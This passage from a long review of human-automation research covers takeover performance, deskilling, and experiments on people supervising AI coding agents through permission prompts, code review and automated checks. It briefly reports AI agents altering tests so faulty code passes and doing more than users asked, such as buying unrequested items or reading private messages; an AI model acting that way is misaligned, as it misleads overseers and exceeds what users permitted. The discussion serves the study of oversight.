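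The loss seemed to begin when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who still has to choose the action must keep thinking about the situation.

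The method also measures only how consistently performance changed, not by how much. Onnasch and colleagues treated every statistically significant difference alike and counted every non-significant one as a tie. A one-second delay and a one-minute delay could therefore produce the same τ.

A designer needs to know the size of the lumberjack effect as well as its direction. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 10,000 flights, and a higher degree of automation raises the chance that a failure leads to an accident from 1% to 3%. That adds two accidents per million flights. If the same automation prevents ten accidents per million flights in routine flying, it still reduces the total by eight, so the lumberjack effect alone is not an argument for less automation.

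### A challenge from nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation improved their measured situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. It did not significantly change their workload or how well they dealt with failures.

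*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes this experiment and three others from the same field. In one of them, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators supported it when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

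In another experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after failures. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system, so the results are weaker evidence about licensed crews.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections to the main experiment:

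- The procedure system never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, and a working aid might well help operators deal with that.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
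- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection seems the most important. These crews had a plant fault and an aid that still worked, whereas a supervisor whose aid stops working has to do without it. The experiment is good evidence that automated procedures don't necessarily make operators worse at handling plant faults, which are much of what operators deal with. But it provides little evidence about what happens when the procedure system itself gives wrong instructions.

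The objection that there were too few crews is also serious. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed. Each crew also went through several scenarios that all involved a stuck valve, so the later faults can hardly have surprised them.

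Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion that designers lack evidence for applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. Their doubt also rests on a more general view, shared with the sociologist Charles Perrow, that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers can't deduce from experiments on simple tasks how people will perform in a control room.

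They are probably right on the narrower point that the laboratory evidence doesn't justify confident predictions about control rooms, but their own experiments don't show that the effect is absent there. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its relevance to real work settings an open question. To settle it, researchers would need to test many more professional crews than anyone has so far, and make the aid itself fail unexpectedly during those tests.

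### A larger test in simulated air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, avoided the problem of small samples by testing 204 students. The students managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

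Half the students used a lower degree of automation. It highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including some that would pass safely, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, it dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts, and the students had to find and resolve the other six themselves.

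Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed than students with the lower degree. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the required separation. However, the share of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.14). Students with the lower degree of automation also intervened more often when there was no conflict.

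This is better evidence of a delay than any of the small experiments provide, and the two conditions fall on either side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified. It doesn't show which step caused the delay, because the measured time includes noticing, working out the situation again, deciding and acting, and nobody questioned the students about their situation awareness. Students using the lower degree of automation were already comparing flight paths to judge the highlighted pairs, so they may simply have been more likely to look at the right aircraft.

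Every three minutes, the students also rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on ten-point scales. Griffiths and colleagues used the two ratings before each failure to predict how the student would cope with it. A rise of one point above the student's own average had these effects on the odds of resolving a missed conflict:

- Higher workload divided the odds by 1.75.
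- Higher fatigue divided them by 1.40.
- Higher trust multiplied them by 1.36.

A student who would normally resolve 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% if her workload rose by one point, about 74% if her fatigue rose by one point, and about 84% if her trust rose by one point. Students who were on average more tired than others also resolved fewer conflicts.

The trust result is surprising if trust leads to complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a student's trust rises as she learns to predict the automation's behavior, and this knowledge would also help her spot its mistakes. But the experimenters didn't manipulate trust, workload or fatigue. A student might have reported more trust and less workload simply because she was coping well.

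The predictions have also been inconsistent between experiments. In an earlier experiment with the same higher degree of automation, Griffiths and others found that a rise in trust slowed students down, by almost ten seconds per point among those who were already trusting. A rise in fatigue made the least tired students faster. The new experiment repeated neither result, and workload mattered this time, though it hadn't before. Griffiths and colleagues hope that future systems will adjust the automation when operators are in a vulnerable state, but the findings are too inconsistent to choose yet which ratings should trigger the adjustment.

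Workload, fatigue and trust predicted success about equally well under both degrees of automation, so the experiment provides no evidence that tired or overloaded supervisors are at risk only when the automation does most of the work.

### How long drivers take

Driving researchers have studied takeovers more than anyone else, mostly in simulators. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies that reported 520 average takeover times. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover time in these studies usually runs from the warning, or from the event itself if there is no warning, until the driver first brakes, steers or otherwise resumes control.

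Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone. They were slower if they had been doing a visual task, and especially if they were holding a device such as a phone, which they first had to put down.

Average takeover times are hard to interpret because drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent. A driver who responds in two seconds because a stationary car is ahead hasn't shown that two seconds are enough to take over safely. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers decided sooner but generally made worse decisions. They probably spent less time working out what was happening around them, which is the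 step that is hardest to assess by timing their responses.

People take much longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at motorway speed without any emergency. Takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when drivers had been reading. A car that can predict when it will reach the end of its operating area could allow for this by requesting the takeover early.

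Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis of 51 experiments covered both the timing and the quality of takeovers. Doing other tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks that used the same senses or movements as driving. Evidence that shorter warnings impaired performance was weak, which is a reason for some caution about Gold's result. Displays that gave drivers extra information during the takeover did not help, possibly because a driver with a few seconds to act has little time to read an explanation.

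### After the hands return

Drivers may steer badly for some time after taking back the wheel. In 2014 Natasha Merat and colleagues published a simulator experiment in which the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. When the handovers were predictable, drivers looked more steadily at the road, and after about ten seconds they also steered more steadily. But in both conditions, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of the car's position in its lane.

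The 40-second result comes from one simulator, so it would be wrong to treat it as a general constant, and unsteady steering isn't necessarily dangerous on an empty road. Still, the result shows that takeover time, as usually measured, leaves out the final step of steadying the steering, which may take a long time.

Part of the difficulty is physical. In a test-track experiment published in 2016, Holly Russell and colleagues changed either a car's steering response or its speed while it drove itself. Drivers who then took over steered differently from normal and needed time to adjust. A pilot has the same problem when taking over from an autopilot that has been compensating for ice.

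The delays look longer as distances. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second:

| Event | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis | 2.72 seconds | 98 metres |
| Slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 25.7 seconds | 928 metres |
| Steering becomes stable in Merat and colleagues' experiment | 35–40 seconds | 1,264–1,444 metres |

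UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car at up to 130 km/h and let the driver do something else. When the driver has to take over, the system must issue a request and keep driving while it waits. If she doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down and stops. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, and at top speed it travels 361 metres in that time. It may start sooner if the car has a severe fault, and the system must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent.

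Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, so most drivers should manage to take the wheel before the car starts to stop. But that figure is an average of study averages, which hides slow individuals, and some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have missed the deadline. The regulation sensibly makes the car stop in such cases, although a car stopping on a motorway is also a hazard. It deals less well with drivers who take over promptly, because the system then gives them control even if they don't yet fully understand the traffic situation and need another half minute to steer steadily.

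The ten-second rule also does not protect drivers using simpler systems that require them to watch the road throughout. These drivers may have to act immediately, and if the system misses a hazard, it may give no warning.

### Do pilots forget how to fly?

The experiments so far involve people who could do the task by hand shortly before the automation took over. Bainbridge worried that supervisors who rarely practise would lose that ability. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with varying amounts of automation, while the researchers graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about.

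The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they lost the map display, some struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position. Others had difficulty deciding which navigation step came next or recognising that an instrument had failed.

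This partly contradicts Bainbridge's prediction about manual skill, but it supports her concern about knowledge. The pilots had retained the takeover skills of acting and steadying the aircraft better than those of rebuilding a picture of the situation and deciding what to do. Training that only has pilots fly by hand with the map display on would therefore practise the skills they are least likely to have lost.

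Pilots whose thoughts strayed more from the flight when automation was on also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may retain these skills if they stay engaged while supervising, for instance by working out what should come next. That is plausible, but skill could also explain the engagement, since a pilot who finds navigation easy may find it easier to stay interested. The experiment included only 16 pilots and did not test them before their years of automated flying, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost, or whether some had never been very good at navigating without a map.

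### Learning a skill with AI assistance

Someone who learns a job with automation from the start may have no manual skill to lose. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied this in a randomised trial published in 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers knew Python but not Trio. Only half could use an AI assistant, which answered questions and wrote code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

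The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and correcting faults in code). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A likely reason is that the programmers without AI had more practice with errors. They typically ran into three during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. A programmer who has to fix an error learns how the library behaves, and she needs that kind of knowledge when an agent's code fails and she has to repair it by hand.

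How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Programmers who handed over the whole task, or relied on the AI to fix their errors, scored below 40% on average. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or asked follow-up questions about the code it had written, scored 65% or more. Endsley and Kiris's distinction between active and passive processing could explain this, but so could differences between the programmers. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned which programmers could use AI, but the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

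The trial measured what people learned in a single session with a chat assistant rather than an agent that works independently. A programmer might catch up over the following months, or might fall further behind if she never has to write such code herself. The trial also studied people acquiring a new skill, so it doesn't show whether experienced workers, including doctors who lose access to an AI aid, keep the skills they already have.

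For supervisors, the lower debugging scores matter more than the time saved. An experienced programmer who takes over from an agent can draw on years of fixing her own mistakes, but a beginner who has always had an agent to fix mistakes would have to learn to debug during the takeover.

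## Experiments with people supervising AI coding agents

Programmers can fix errors in an agent's code only if they notice them. Experiments on people supervising coding agents mostly test whether they notice problems, either when the agent asks for permission to act or when it delivers finished work. The experiments discussed here all date from 2026. Most are small and use short tasks, and the largest comes from a company that sells a coding agent.

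### How a programmer supervises an agent

Before the agent starts, the programmer states the goal in ordinary language and may ask for a plan to approve or change. While it works, she answers permission prompts for single actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. When it finishes, she reviews the result by reading the code, running it or trying her own examples.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers spread their oversight throughout their work with an agent, and some begin when they configure it. Many don't read every line of code the agent writes. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers instead controlled agents through instructions, plan approval and testing. It also cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to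 between 10,000 and 20,000.

A programmer often has to think of a possible error before she can test for it, unlike a pilot checking her altitude, and the next error will probably be of a different kind. Faulty code can also be tidy, come with a confident summary and pass its tests, which the agent may have changed. A code reviewer can look for as long as she likes and still miss the error, whereas Mackworth's observers had a moment to catch each double jump of the pointer.

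Permission prompts can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

### Hidden defects in code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a hidden defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

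One task was to add up the charges on gym members' accounts. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got in each case:

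| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible error, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in all but six tasks, so laziness explains few of the failures. In 28 of the 43 unresolved cases, they checked something that didn't reveal the defect. Telling them to check more would probably have helped less than telling them what the supplied checks didn't cover.

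Participants also usually did not know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on resolved defects and 5.8 on unresolved ones, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

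After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 51% of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement, as one participant said the results made them think there "might be a trap". Still, the improvement gives some support to the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that managers plant known errors and tell reviewers how they did.

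The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants resolved 50% of hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 9% when one correct task came in between. This could mean that a single success is enough to restore trust. But the 50% is 12 of 24 tasks, done by 12 people, and the 9% is one of 11 tasks, done by six people. If participants had resolved three more defects in the second group, the figure would have been 36%, close to the average for the whole experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and even that may be too strong given how many comparisons they made.

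The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 noticed that another program wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes. Skill mattered too, with beginners resolving 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

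### Judging work that looks right

Reviewers might do better if they checked something shorter than a whole program. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, such as that a list is in order. Participants saw a correct function with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was right.

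The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. In signal detection terms, rejecting 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. Beyond any reluctance to object, the programmers had trouble telling the two kinds apart, and they were equally confident about both.

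The worst case was an assertion about finding the elements that two lists share. It failed only if the first list contained a duplicate, and only 10% of those who saw it realised it was wrong. Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall, and incomplete ones made people more confident than no explanation. The models that wrote the assertions are old, but that matters less here because the experiment tested the people reading them.

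*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 385 people accepted or rejected a proposed code change. They accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was complex. Labels saying whether a person or an AI had written the change had no statistically supported effect, so marking code as machine-made is unlikely to make reviewers much better at catching its faults.

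A better display may help people find an agent's errors faster without making their judgments more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display for an agent that browses the web to answer questions. It showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, twelve people found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. Some had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

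People may also know less about code they have only supervised. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly gave 54 students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built a better game in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the game without the agent. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, although students who were less interested to begin with might also have accepted more edits. Poor understanding is a problem for review because a programmer who doesn't know how her code handles refunds is unlikely to think of testing them.

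Checking also takes effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased programmers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. Its explanation is that they still had to understand the code and also had to compare it with what the AI had told them.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on permission prompts. Anthropic is an AI company that sells the coding agent Claude Code, whose "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through, each tester saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The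 command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check alone caught 800 and people alone caught six, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
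| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

People were also a weaker backup to the check than their overall refusal rate suggests. They refused six of the 116 commands that it allowed, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's. Perhaps the commands it allowed also looked less dangerous to people. Six is a small number, but a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the cases were independent.

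Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

The experiment has a big advantage over most laboratory work on monitoring because it gave each person only one failure among many ordinary prompts, yet had enough people to measure the result to within about two percentage points.

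The study's main weakness is that the testers weren't working in their own codebases. Someone who could lose a month of her own work might read a prompt more carefully than someone hired for a study. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. Having nothing of their own at risk seems likely to matter more, so 13.6% is probably too low for programmers protecting something they care about. Even if people had refused three times as many commands, though, the check would still have stopped more than twice as many as they did.

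Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers can leave an agent running longer if it doesn't keep stopping to ask. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but other researchers might choose different commands and find that the check catches fewer. More importantly, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100% and be useless, so a full comparison would also count the safe commands each side refused.

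### Better prompts and fewer prompts

The testers' poor results might be due to the prompts as much as to the testers themselves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what a prompt shows. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

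| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the estimated eight-point difference between the last two displays is within the margin of error.

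These volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, although the danger was arguably harder to see. A likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good cause to be suspicious. A programmer who meets one dangerous request in a thousand would probably do worse than the 24% figure suggests, even with the best display. She would also need nearly half an hour to answer 50 such prompts.

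Another approach is to ask less often, so that people have more attention for each prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

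People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went too far. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to people for approval. These people blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer prompts didn't help them. A third group set rules in advance for when the assistant could act, had to ask or must never act. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than the first group's.

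Yan's result is a reason not to assume that people will judge well once a machine has removed the routine prompts. But 18 prompts in a few minutes are hardly enough to tire anyone, and the lowest refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment came after 50 prompts. Some of the excessive actions were also mild. For example, most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might have welcomed.

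### Should machines do the routine checks?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for handing over nearly everything. It claims that agents can do every job of human code review at lower cost, and that the faster agents write code, the more human review turns into a formality under time pressure. A more moderate proposal is to let machines check single actions and keep people for larger decisions, such as the plan, the design and changes that nobody can undo. The argument for it goes like this:

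1. People stop few dangerous commands, and fewer as the prompts go on.
2. An automated check stops most of them and doesn't tire.
3. Answering prompts uses attention that would do more good elsewhere.

Anthropic's experiment supports the first two steps well, at least for commands that are clearly dangerous. By a rough calculation, the prompts then add little protection. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one more dangerous action, since they caught six commands in 1,053 that the check had allowed. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, so this would take nearly 400 hours.

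The third step has much weaker support. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they think about plans. But a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else, and the figure doesn't show how many bad plans users accept. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, but 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review. The experiments with hidden defects and assertions suggest that they were right to worry. People do better at those tasks than at spotting a rare dangerous command, but not well enough to be the only safeguard.

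Freeing people's attention also doesn't guarantee that they can use it to steer agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard for supervising several coding agents at once. With these tools, the developers completed tasks 63% faster and handled one more agent at their busiest, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. In terms of the fan-out formula, the tools probably cut the time agents spent waiting without making each intervention any better.

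Opponents can also say that the comparison is unfair to people because it sets a well-developed check against a poor prompt. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since better information more than halved unsafe approvals. That is a good reason to improve the prompts that remain, but a weaker reason to keep all of them, given how long the better ones take to read.

A different objection is that an action can be safe but unwanted. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Often only the user knows what she meant, but she may learn more about whether the agent did what she wanted from the finished changes than from 50 separate approval prompts. The objection therefore supports reviewing the result carefully more than approving each step.

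*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing code from people and from AI. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29% when AI had written the code, compared with 15% when a person had. If machines write, check and approve a change, there may be nobody who can explain it when it fails. But a person who approved it without reading it can't explain it either. A company could address this problem better by naming someone who must understand each important change than by counting approvals.

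On balance, the case for automating routine permission checks is strong if the automated check works about as well on other commands as on those Anthropic tried and doesn't block too much safe work. The exception is an action whose failure would do enough harm to justify 400 hours of prompts to stop it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using. To review such changes, a person needs evidence like that in Hossain and colleagues' fuller displays, and enough time to read it.

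The check can still allow dangerous actions. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, discuss a similar problem with security alerts on submarines. They propose recording everything the machine handles alone and requiring a person to review a sample regularly, but they haven't tested the idea. If a reviewer examined 1,000 randomly chosen actions by a coding agent and found none dangerous, she could be fairly confident that fewer than three in 1,000 overall were dangerous, but only if she could recognise a dangerous action. Planting errors in the sample could test whether she can.

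## Records and surveys from work with deployed systems

Unlike most of the experiments, records from cars, clinics and software companies cover people who supervise machines for weeks or months with their own safety, patients or projects at stake. But nobody assigns them to automation at random. Drivers switch it on when the road looks easy, and programmers choose which jobs to delegate. Researchers also seldom know how many failures occurred. If a log lists 30 failures that supervisors caught, the total may have been 31 or 300.

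### Drivers with partial automation

Partial automation requires the driver to watch the road the whole time. Researchers study it by fitting cars with cameras and recorders and letting people drive as usual.

Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month in a joint study by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Ten volunteers got a car that could only keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the rest got a Volvo that could also keep itself in its lane. After a month, drivers using the Volvo's lane-keeping were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as at the start. Once they were used to it, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

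Where drivers look is more direct evidence of their attention than whether they hold the wheel, since they can let go and still watch the road. Morando and colleagues (2021), also at MIT, analysed 290 occasions on which Tesla owners switched off Autopilot, the company's partial automation system. Drivers looked at the road less and at things unrelated to driving more before switching it off than afterwards. They didn't make up for this with longer looks ahead.

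An earlier MIT study by Fridman and colleagues, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), was more reassuring. It examined nearly 19,000 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off. In almost half of these, the driver was anticipating or reacting to a difficult situation, and the drivers appeared to stay alert enough to handle it. However, the sample included only cases in which the driver took over, so the study can't show how often drivers failed to notice a problem.

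Drivers may also behave differently in a borrowed car than in their own. A 2019 study by Virginia Tech researchers for the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, included drivers of both kinds of car. Owners familiar with partial automation were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when it was on as when it was off. People with less experience of it, driving borrowed cars, were less distracted when it was on. This fits the change over a month in the Volvo study, and suggests that a test with new users could be wrong even about the direction of the effect. But the owners had also chosen to buy the technology, so experience may not be the only difference between the groups.

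Drivers choose when to use automation and when to look at their phones, which also complicates all these comparisons. Someone who waits until the automation is on to read a message will use her phone more with automation than without it, even if her total use stays the same. She may also be safer than if she had read the message while steering. Drivers also tend to use automation on motorways in light traffic, where they might look away more often anyway. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that drivers attend less while automation is on, but weaker evidence that automation makes them more distracted overall.

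### What drivers learn from attention alerts

Carmakers use alerts to keep drivers attentive. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT reported on a test of Autopilot's alerts. Fourteen people who had never used the system drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The car judged attention from the force on the steering wheel, and about half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but hadn't moved it enough.

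Drivers usually responded to a warning within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and fewer warnings escalated after the first week. But camera recordings showed that, as the weeks passed, drivers did more unrelated things, looked away more and had their hands off the wheel more often around the time of a warning. They also took their hands off again sooner after it stopped. They had apparently learned how much inattention the system allowed. A carmaker that saw only the car's own log might instead conclude that they had become more attentive.

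Alerts can still help, since even a driver who only wants to silence a warning may glance at the road. If a camera tracks the driver's eyes, nudging the steering wheel should be less likely to silence the warning, though the camera can't detect whether she understands what she is looking at. When the Institute rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it judged one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings assess design features such as monitoring and warnings, so they don't measure how many crashes a better system would prevent.

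Drivers may also have the wrong idea of what they are supervising. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. All three systems required constant supervision. Differences in design and marketing may explain the gap, but so may differences in who buys the cars.

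Crash records don't show whether the harm from lost attention outweighs the benefit of the automation. In analyses of Nissan and BMW vehicles published in 2024, the Institute and its sister organisation found little convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes that features such as automatic emergency braking don't already prevent. They also found no clear rise in crashes, though the glance data might suggest one. Crashes are rare, and insurers usually don't know whether the system was on at the time, so a moderate effect in either direction could go undetected.

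### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Records from Polish clinics raise the question of whether working with automation makes experienced people worse at doing the task without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the colon looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. An AI system marks possible growths on the screen, while the doctor still controls the camera and decides what to remove.

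Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Nineteen doctors took part, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The main comparison was between unassisted examinations in the three months before and the three months after:

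| Examinations | Patients with an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unassisted | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unassisted | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, assisted | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in unassisted examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If using AI caused the fall, then in about six of every hundred patients examined without it, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

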